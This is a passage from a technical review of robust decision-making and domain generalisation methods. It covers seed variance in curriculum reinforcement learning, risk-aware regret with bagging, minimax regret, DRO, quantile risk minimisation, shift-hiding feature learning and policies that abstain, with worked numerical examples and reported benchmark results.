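| Labyrinth, one of the eight (success) | 8 | 51% (45) | 45% (34) | 69% (37) |
| Four-legged robot (success) | 5 | 1.0% (0.0) | 2.6% (0.6) | 4.0% (0.4) |

In the driving experiments by Jiang and colleagues, returns from robust PLR varied about as much across training runs as those from domain randomisation. The two versions that kept ice at its real frequency had a standard deviation of only about 19. With ten runs per method, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The reduction in variation seems to come from correcting the frequency of ice, since maximising regret without the correction didn't produce it.

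The maze results from Mead and colleagues, in which PLR and ACCEL both used the MaxMC score, are more favourable to regret-based teachers. With eight runs per method, one standard deviation must be about 2.2 times another for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The difference in spread between ACCEL and domain randomisation over the eight mazes just passes this test, but rounding in the published figures could account for that. Higher success rates also leave less room for variation. In the Labyrinth, all three standard deviations are so large that many policies must have solved it nearly always or hardly ever.

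For the four-legged robot, *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) reports the smallest spread for domain randomisation, but its policies almost always failed, so the small spread is no advantage. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), domain randomisation was both better and more consistent on one hand-designed puzzle, where it succeeded every time and robust PLR succeeded 88% of the time (95% interval 52% to 100%). On most of the other hand-designed puzzles, both methods always succeeded.

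Several studies use too few seeds to show whether one method varies more between runs than another. With five seeds per method, as in the original PAIRED experiments and the robot study, one standard deviation has to be about 3.1 times another for the difference to be significant. COvolve's two runs give almost no information about spread. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used more seeds in some experiments, but their map of the positions in which a mouse finds the cheese covers only the first of eight seeds, so it doesn't show whether other runs miss the same positions.

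Too few seeds can also distort the choice of training settings. Rutherford and colleagues used three seeds to tune the methods for their robot and maze tests, and one for XLand-Minigrid. If 20 equally good settings were each run once, and single runs had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score would be about 9 points above average by luck.

### Adding sampling variation to the objective

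Barnhard, Opocher and Singh (2026), in *Stable Policy Learning*, make variation part of the objective. Their setting is an experiment that determines whom to treat. The population stays the same, but a different random sample of participants could have led to a different policy. They define the risk-aware regret of a learning method as

expected regret + ρ × variance of the learned policy's welfare across samples,

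where ρ is the price of variation and welfare, as before, is the average outcome.

Suppose the best policy has a welfare of 10. A steady method always produces a policy with a welfare of 7, and a risky one produces 10 or 5 with equal probability. The risky method has the lower expected regret, 2.5 against 3, but its variance is 6.25. The steady method is therefore better by this criterion if ρ is above 0.08.

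The penalty can be too large. If the steady method always produced 5, it could never do better than the risky one, but the criterion would still favour it for ρ above 0.4. Barnhard and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and present the criterion as an approximation for modest risks.

Their main theorem bounds the variance in terms of stability, measured by b, the largest change in welfare that replacing one participant can cause. With n participants, the variance is at most nb²/4, and the probability that regret exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/(nb²)). If n = 1,000 and b = 0.001, regret exceeds its expected value by 0.05 or more in fewer than 1% of samples. The theorem applies to any learning method, however complex its policies.

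To make a method more stable, they propose policy-vote bagging:

1. Draw many subsamples of m participants from the n in the experiment.
2. Estimate the treatment effects separately from each subsample.
3. For each type of person, let a subsample vote for treatment if its estimated effect is not negative.
4. Treat people of that type with a probability equal to the share of votes for treatment.

If a policy is trained on every possible subsample of 100 out of 1,000 participants, and each person's treatment probability is the share of policies that assign them treatment, replacing one participant affects only a tenth of the policies. Nobody's treatment probability can then change by more than 10 percentage points. Using the majority decision instead could bring back abrupt changes, because a change in one policy could switch the decision for a whole group.

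In this example, the general theorem's bound on the variance is ten times the largest possible variance, so it isn't useful. Barnhard and colleagues therefore prove a sharper bound for bagging. Averaging over all subsamples, instead of using one at random, multiplies the bound on the variance by m/n, which is 0.1 here, and leaves expected welfare unchanged. Averaging over 50 random subsamples multiplies the bound by 0.118.

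For most researchers, the more relevant comparison is with a policy learned from the full sample. Smaller subsamples give less accurate estimates, which must be weighed against any reduction in variation. If the squared error of the estimated effects falls in proportion to 1/m, as it does for simple models of the correct form, using the full sample gives the best rate. Subsampling can help when accuracy improves more slowly, the experiment is small and reducing variation is important. In a toy example with three participants, the full sample is best unless the researcher is strongly averse to risk, in which case subsamples of one person are better.

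These results are purely theoretical and assume that the policy will apply to the population the sample came from. A policy can be stable across samples and still fail in another population, because every sample may support the same wrong rule.

Averaging can also reduce variation between seeds. In the earlier maze example, a developer who picks one of the five policies at random and keeps it gets a success rate anywhere from 0% to 80%, with an average of 40%. Picking one of the five at random for each attempt also gives 40% overall, but the result no longer depends on which policy the developer kept. If the developer can test the policies in the conditions where they will be used, keeping the best one is likely to do better than either method.

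## Test conditions that nobody foresaw

Developers often can't test a policy in the conditions where people will use it, because nobody has foreseen those conditions. Minimax regret and DRO protect against every distribution in the ambiguity set, but the developer has to define that set before training. It may contain a list of clinics, every distribution whose importance weights stay within a limit, or all the mazes that a generator can produce. The guarantee comes from taking the maximum over this set, so it doesn't cover a distribution outside the set unless the developer can show that the distribution resembles one inside it.

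### A light of a new colour

Suppose a delivery robot has learned from thousands of examples to stop at red lights and drive on at green ones. The city then installs blue lights. The right response to them may be to stop or to drive on. The right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0.

Suppose two policies trained only on red and green lights behave identically at those lights, but one stops at blue lights and the other drives on. Their returns are equal on every training example, so no amount of such data can show which policy is better. The wrong action at a blue light has a regret of 1, whether blue means stop or go. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 0.5 under either meaning, and no policy can guarantee less. A teacher that can't produce blue lights can't help, just as it couldn't help the mouse when the cheese was always in the corner. Uniform training over a known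 domain also requires someone to know that the domain includes blue lights.

Including both meanings of blue in the ambiguity set doesn't solve the problem. Every policy then has a largest regret of at least 0.5. A robot that tosses a coin at blue lights reaches this minimum even if it also runs 40% of red lights, so minimax regret doesn't rank a robot that always stops at red above it. Training stalled for the same reason in the T-shaped mazes. If the set also includes distributions in which red means go and green means stop, tossing a coin at every light is a minimax regret policy and the training data are useless. The developer therefore has to restrict the set using knowledge from outside the data.

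### The price of a larger set

ColoredMNIST, the digit task in which colour misleads the classifier, illustrates a possible drawback of a larger set. The classifier has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The data come from several sources, called domains. A digit's shape indicates the correct class 75% of the time in every domain, but the reliability of its colour varies between domains.

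| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy using colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy using shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Best achievable accuracy | 80% | 90% | 90% |

In the training domains, colour alone is as good as colour and shape together, because colour is right more often whenever the two disagree. ERM, DRO and minimax regret over these two domains all select the classifier that uses colour. It even has zero regret in both. (In the test domain, the best classifier reads the colours backwards.)

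If the developer adds the test domain to the set, the largest regret is 80 percentage points for colour and 15 for shape, which is the lowest any classifier can achieve. But using shape lowers accuracy by 5 points in one familiar domain and 15 in the other. If familiar cases come equally from both, switching to shape raises average accuracy only if more than about 13% of future cases come from the reversed domain. A larger set can also require more data, because the error term in the MRO bound grows with the largest importance weight.

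Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, trained small neural networks on this task. ERM reached 27.9% in the test domain, and GroupDRO, which minimises the largest risk over the training domains, reached 29.0%. V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between training domains, reached 71.6% when it started from a network already trained with ERM. V-REx relies on the assumption that features whose accuracy varies between training domains are unreliable. The assumption holds in this task because the accuracy of colour differs between the two training domains and the accuracy of shape doesn't.

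### ERM on unseen domains

ColoredMNIST's designers built it around a misleading feature, so it favours methods that look for one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made a broader comparison with DomainBed, a benchmark they published in 2021. They tuned ERM as carefully as the specialised methods, and none of those methods beat it by more than one point on average. In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski explain that these results differ from earlier ones because many earlier papers deliberately tested on a single, unreasonably difficult shift.

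Eastwood and colleagues later reported average accuracy over five of DomainBed's image collections, with each domain held out in turn. ERM averaged 63.3%. V-REx, which had done so well on the coloured digits, averaged 61.9%, and GroupDRO averaged 60.9%. CORAL, which makes the statistics of a network's features similar across domains, did best at 64.6%. Its lead of 1.3 points over ERM was slightly larger than in the original study.

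Loukas and colleagues also got mixed results when they tested rebalancing in 2024, as did Freni and colleagues when they tested random forests in 2025. These results don't show that any method reliably beats ERM on unseen domains.

### ERM in a repeated game

Rosenfeld and colleagues give a theoretical reason why ERM is hard to beat. They study a game that lasts T rounds and starts from a fixed list of domains. Each round has three steps:

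1. The learner chooses a model.
2. An adversary chooses a weight for each domain. The weights add up to 1.
3. The learner's loss is the weighted sum of the model's risks in the domains. The learner can then use this round's data to choose the next model.

In this game, "regret" instead means the learner's total loss minus that of the single model that would have been best over all T rounds.

If the weights can't be negative, each round's test distribution is a mixture of the listed domains, which Rosenfeld and colleagues call interpolation. They prove that if no single model is best in every domain, every learner's regret can grow at least as fast as log T. ERM, which here means refitting the model to all the rounds so far, achieves this rate. Its regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

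Extrapolation allows weights as low as −α. Suppose a model has risks of 0.1 and 0.3 in two domains and α is 0.5. The worst weights are then −0.5 and 1.5, and the loss is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, which is higher than the risk in either domain. Such weights may not match any real distribution, because they can give some cases a negative probability.

Extrapolation is much harder. If the adversary can respond to each model, no learner can guarantee that regret per round shrinks to zero. If the adversary must choose all its weights in advance, the lowest achievable regret grows like √T. ERM achieves this rate with a random term added to its objective, but only if it can find a nearly optimal model each time. Subtracting one risk from another can create many local minima, and the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general solution is unlikely. After 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and log T is about 9, so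 the difference in regret is modest compared with the difference in computation.

These theorems assume that the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which is not true of neural networks. They also describe a learner that keeps retraining on new domains, whereas a deployed policy may meet a new condition only once. Their notion of extrapolation is also narrow. To write ColoredMNIST's test domain as a combination of its training domains, the weights must be 8 and −7, because 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. An ambiguity set that allowed such weights would also include extreme reversals of every other difference between the domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves note that ERM is optimal in their model but often fails in practice, and conclude that reweighting known domains may be the wrong way to describe new ones.

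### Training on the worst mixture of environments

*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) replaces the uniform distribution over environments with the worst one for the learner. An opponent chooses this distribution without seeing the policy. The opponent maximises regret instead of minimising return, so it gains nothing from environments without rewards.

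The worst distribution is often not uniform. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown winning probabilities, and each reward counted 90% as much as the one before. The worst distribution gave both machines the same distribution of winning probabilities, so the learner had no reason at the start to prefer either one. It also put somewhat more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1 than a uniform distribution does.

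Kleine Buening and colleagues then generated five sets of 16 random environments. The minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the best policy for the uniform distribution. This was expected because they tested both policies on the same environments. A harder test used an unlimited number of environments with five states and two actions, for which the algorithm could find only approximate solutions. The minimax policy was the most robust over six test distributions, including the uniform one. This is evidence that it remains robust when environments occur with new frequencies, but all six distributions contained the same general kind of environment.

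### Unfamiliar teammates

An agent that has to cooperate with partners it has never met faces a similar problem. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) treat each partner as a separate environment. They trained agents for a game in which two cooks prepare tomato soup in a small kitchen and earn 20 points per delivery. The agents trained with ten partner policies. They then played with ten new ones, trained the same way with a different seed, and with partners from Melting Pot, a public benchmark. The table gives averages over three runs and two kitchen layouts.

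| Choice of training partners | Average return, new partners | Lowest return, new partners | Largest regret, new partners | Average return, Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To minimise return | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 | 273.8 |
| To maximise regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 | 206.8 |
| Uniform | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 | 171.8 |
| Copies of the agent only | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 | 101.2 |

Both worst-case methods averaged better than uniform training on every measure, but with only three runs, not all the differences are reliable. The return-minimising method's advantage in average return is about twice its standard error with new partners and nearly five times with Melting Pot partners. The regret-maximising method's advantage with new partners is smaller than its standard error.

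Part of the improvement probably comes from faster learning. Uniform training maximises the average return with the training partners, so it should have scored highest on that measure. It reached only 209.7, compared with 266.9 for the return-minimising method, so the uniformly trained agents had not finished learning. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mixture of partners acted as a curriculum. Longer training might therefore narrow the gap.

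Minimising return worked well here because there was no equivalent of the walled-off maze. The paper assumes that no partner can make the agent's actions irrelevant. Calculating regret also took a lot of computation, because the researchers trained a separate policy for 10 million steps to estimate the best achievable return with each partner. With ten partners and a copy of the agent, that comes to 110 million steps per kitchen, compared with 40 million for the agent itself. The researchers suspect that inaccurate estimates were one reason the regret version did worse.

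Minimax regret did better in a simpler game, where everything could be calculated exactly. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma three times. Each earns 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The agents trained with nine partners and were tested with 512 new ones that behaved similarly.

| Training objective | Average return, training partners | Average return, new partners | Largest regret, new partners |
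|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case return | 7.69 | 8.34 | 9.00 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 8.23 | 7.96 | 4.35 |
| Highest average return | 8.54 | 8.07 | 5.63 |

Maximising the worst-case return made the agent prepare for a partner who always defects, so it learned mainly to defect and rarely practised cooperating. Two copies of an agent that always defects earn 3 points each instead of 12, which would account for the regret of 9. The agent trained on regret had the lowest maximum regret but scored slightly lower on average with new partners than the other two agents.

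Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for partners outside the training set. The guarantee assumes that, in every situation, each new partner's action probabilities differ from those of the most similar training partner by at most ε in total. If the game has T steps and no reward exceeds r, the worst-case return falls by at most roughly ε × T² × r / 2, and the largest regret rises by at most roughly twice that amount.

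This guarantee is very weak. In the prisoner's dilemma test, ε was 0.5, so a partner who always cooperated in training could later defect a quarter of the time. The formula then allows the worst-case return to fall by 11.25, although the highest worst-case return in training was only 3. In the experiment, that agent's worst-case return did not fall. The average return has no stronger guarantee, because all the new partners could resemble the worst training partner.

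### Between the average and the worst case

Eastwood and colleagues avoid a hard boundary around the ambiguity set by assuming that training and test domains are independent draws from the same population of domains. Their method, quantile risk minimisation, selects the model with the lowest α-quantile of risk, which is the level that the model's risk does not exceed in a fraction α of domains. Suppose one model has a risk of 0.1 in nine domains out of ten and 0.9 in the tenth, while another has a risk of 0.3 in all of them. The method selects the first model when α is 0.8 and the second when α is 0.95.

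The algorithm calculates the model's average loss in each training domain and fits a smooth curve to the distribution of these losses. It then adjusts the model to lower the α-quantile of the curve. Smoothing extends the curve beyond the largest loss seen in training, so the algorithm can account for somewhat worse domains. As α approaches 1, it puts increasing weight on equalising the losses across domains. On ColoredMNIST it reached 71.4%, close to V-REx.

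A test with many domains used photographs from wildlife cameras, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing.

| Method | Average risk | Risk within which 90% of cameras fall | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

GroupDRO was worse than ERM even on the largest risk, because the test cameras were not the ones whose largest risk it had minimised in training. The quantile method was better on every measure in the table. On a second dataset, where the task is to predict properties of molecules, it cut the largest risk from 16.04 to 7.16 with α at 0.99, while the average risk rose only from 0.051 to 0.053. But that largest risk comes from one of 43,793 test domains, which average fewer than four molecules each, so it may reflect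 a few unusual molecules. The risk at the 99% quantile fell only from 0.49 to 0.46. On DomainBed, the method averaged 64.1%, 0.8 points above ERM.

The method needs many domains to estimate a high quantile. If domains are independent draws, a model fixed in advance has a one in five chance of a higher risk in a new domain than in any of four known ones. An estimate of its 95% quantile from those four domains therefore depends mainly on the assumed shape of the risk distribution. The quantile also doesn't limit the risk in the domains above it, whereas CVaR averages over them.

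Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that real domains are rarely independent draws. They suggest collecting data to make this assumption more realistic, for example by training on 100 randomly chosen US hospitals before deploying the system in all of them. The guarantee still doesn't cover a hospital that opens later or a disease that no hospital has seen.

### Hiding the shift from a detector

Many datasets aren't divided into domains, but developers often know the order in which they collected the data. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses this order to find features that don't change over time. During training, a program tests for a shift in the sequence of features that a network extracts, and the network learns features in which the program can't detect one.

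The detector works as follows:

1. For each new example, it measures the distance from the example's features to the nearest earlier ones.
2. It ranks this distance among the corresponding distances for the earlier examples. Without a shift, every rank is equally likely.
3. A simulated bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets against equal likelihood. If the ranks follow a pattern, the capital grows.

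Without a shift, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. The network is trained to minimise its ordinary loss plus a multiple of the average capital. If the table in a robot's workspace changes colour halfway through data collection, for instance, features that encode the colour raise the capital, so the network learns to drop them.

Majumdar reports that the method generalised much better than ERM in three tests. On a version of ColoredMNIST, it performed about as well as invariant risk minimisation without being given the domain boundaries. In a simulated task, a robot learned to put a block in a bowl after training on 300 demonstrations with three slightly different colour schemes. It remained reliable when the colours of the table and bowl were very different from those in the demonstrations.

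A simpler test, with two numbers as input, shows how much the results depend on the settings. One number matches the right answer 75% of the time. The other starts out more reliable, gradually becomes less so during training, and is usually wrong in the test. The main text describes the method's accuracy as almost equal to the 75% ceiling. However, in a separate series of runs across a range of settings, average test accuracy ranged from 51% to 72%, and was 63% at the settings listed for the main experiment. The setting with the highest training accuracy, 74%, reached 57% in the test. A developer without test data would therefore have trouble choosing the right settings.

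The method can also hide only shifts that occur during data collection. In the robot task, only the amounts of blue and green varied, so the detector could find no shift in features that are sensitive to red, and those features could still fail on a red table. Majumdar adds that a weak detector may miss a shift, and that some problems have a stable prediction rule but no features that hide the shift. Anyone following the advice to collect data that vary in as many relevant ways as possible must again foresee what may vary.

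### Declining to decide

If the delivery robot can ask someone what a blue light means, it can get the information missing from its training data. If asking reduces its reward by 0.1 and always gets the right answer, its regret at a blue light is 0.1 under either meaning, compared with 0.5 if it guesses by coin toss.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* develops a method for learning treatment policies that can leave difficult cases to an expert or a safe default. When a policy abstains, it receives the average outcome of the two treatments plus a bonus p, the advantage of the expert or default over a coin toss. If a patient's expected outcome is 0.6 with one treatment and 0.5 with the other, and p is 0.1, abstaining is worth 0.65. In general, abstaining is better than choosing the better treatment whenever their expected outcomes differ by less than 2p.

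The algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data in half and use the first half to find the policy with the highest estimated welfare.
2. Collect all policies in the class whose estimated welfare is nearly as high.
3. Turn each of them into a policy that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
4. Use the second half of the data to choose the version with the highest estimated welfare, including the bonus.

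Abstention improves on the usual root-n rate. With n participants and a policy class of VC dimension d, the regret bound is of order d/(pn), apart from a logarithm and a factor for the treatment probabilities. If n is 10,000, d is 4 and p is 0.1, this is 0.004, compared with 0.02 for √(d/n). The faster rate depends on counting the bonus as real welfare, so it is misleading if the expert is no better than a coin toss.

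This guarantee covers the population that supplied the data, so the algorithm can fail to abstain in a completely new situation, such as at a blue light. Policies that differ only at blue lights disagree there, as the method requires for abstention. But the second half of the data contains no blue lights either, so a version that abstains at them gets the same score as one that doesn't. A developer who wants caution in new situations could break such ties in favour of abstaining. The algorithm would still not abstain if every policy in the class treated blue as a shade of green, because the policies would all agree.

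A shift detector like Majumdar's could instead warn the developer when conditions change, but it needs to gather evidence over a series of cases, so it might not raise an alarm for the first few blue lights. Asking for help also takes time, so it can work for a delivery robot that is able to wait at a junction but not for a car that is already sliding on ice.
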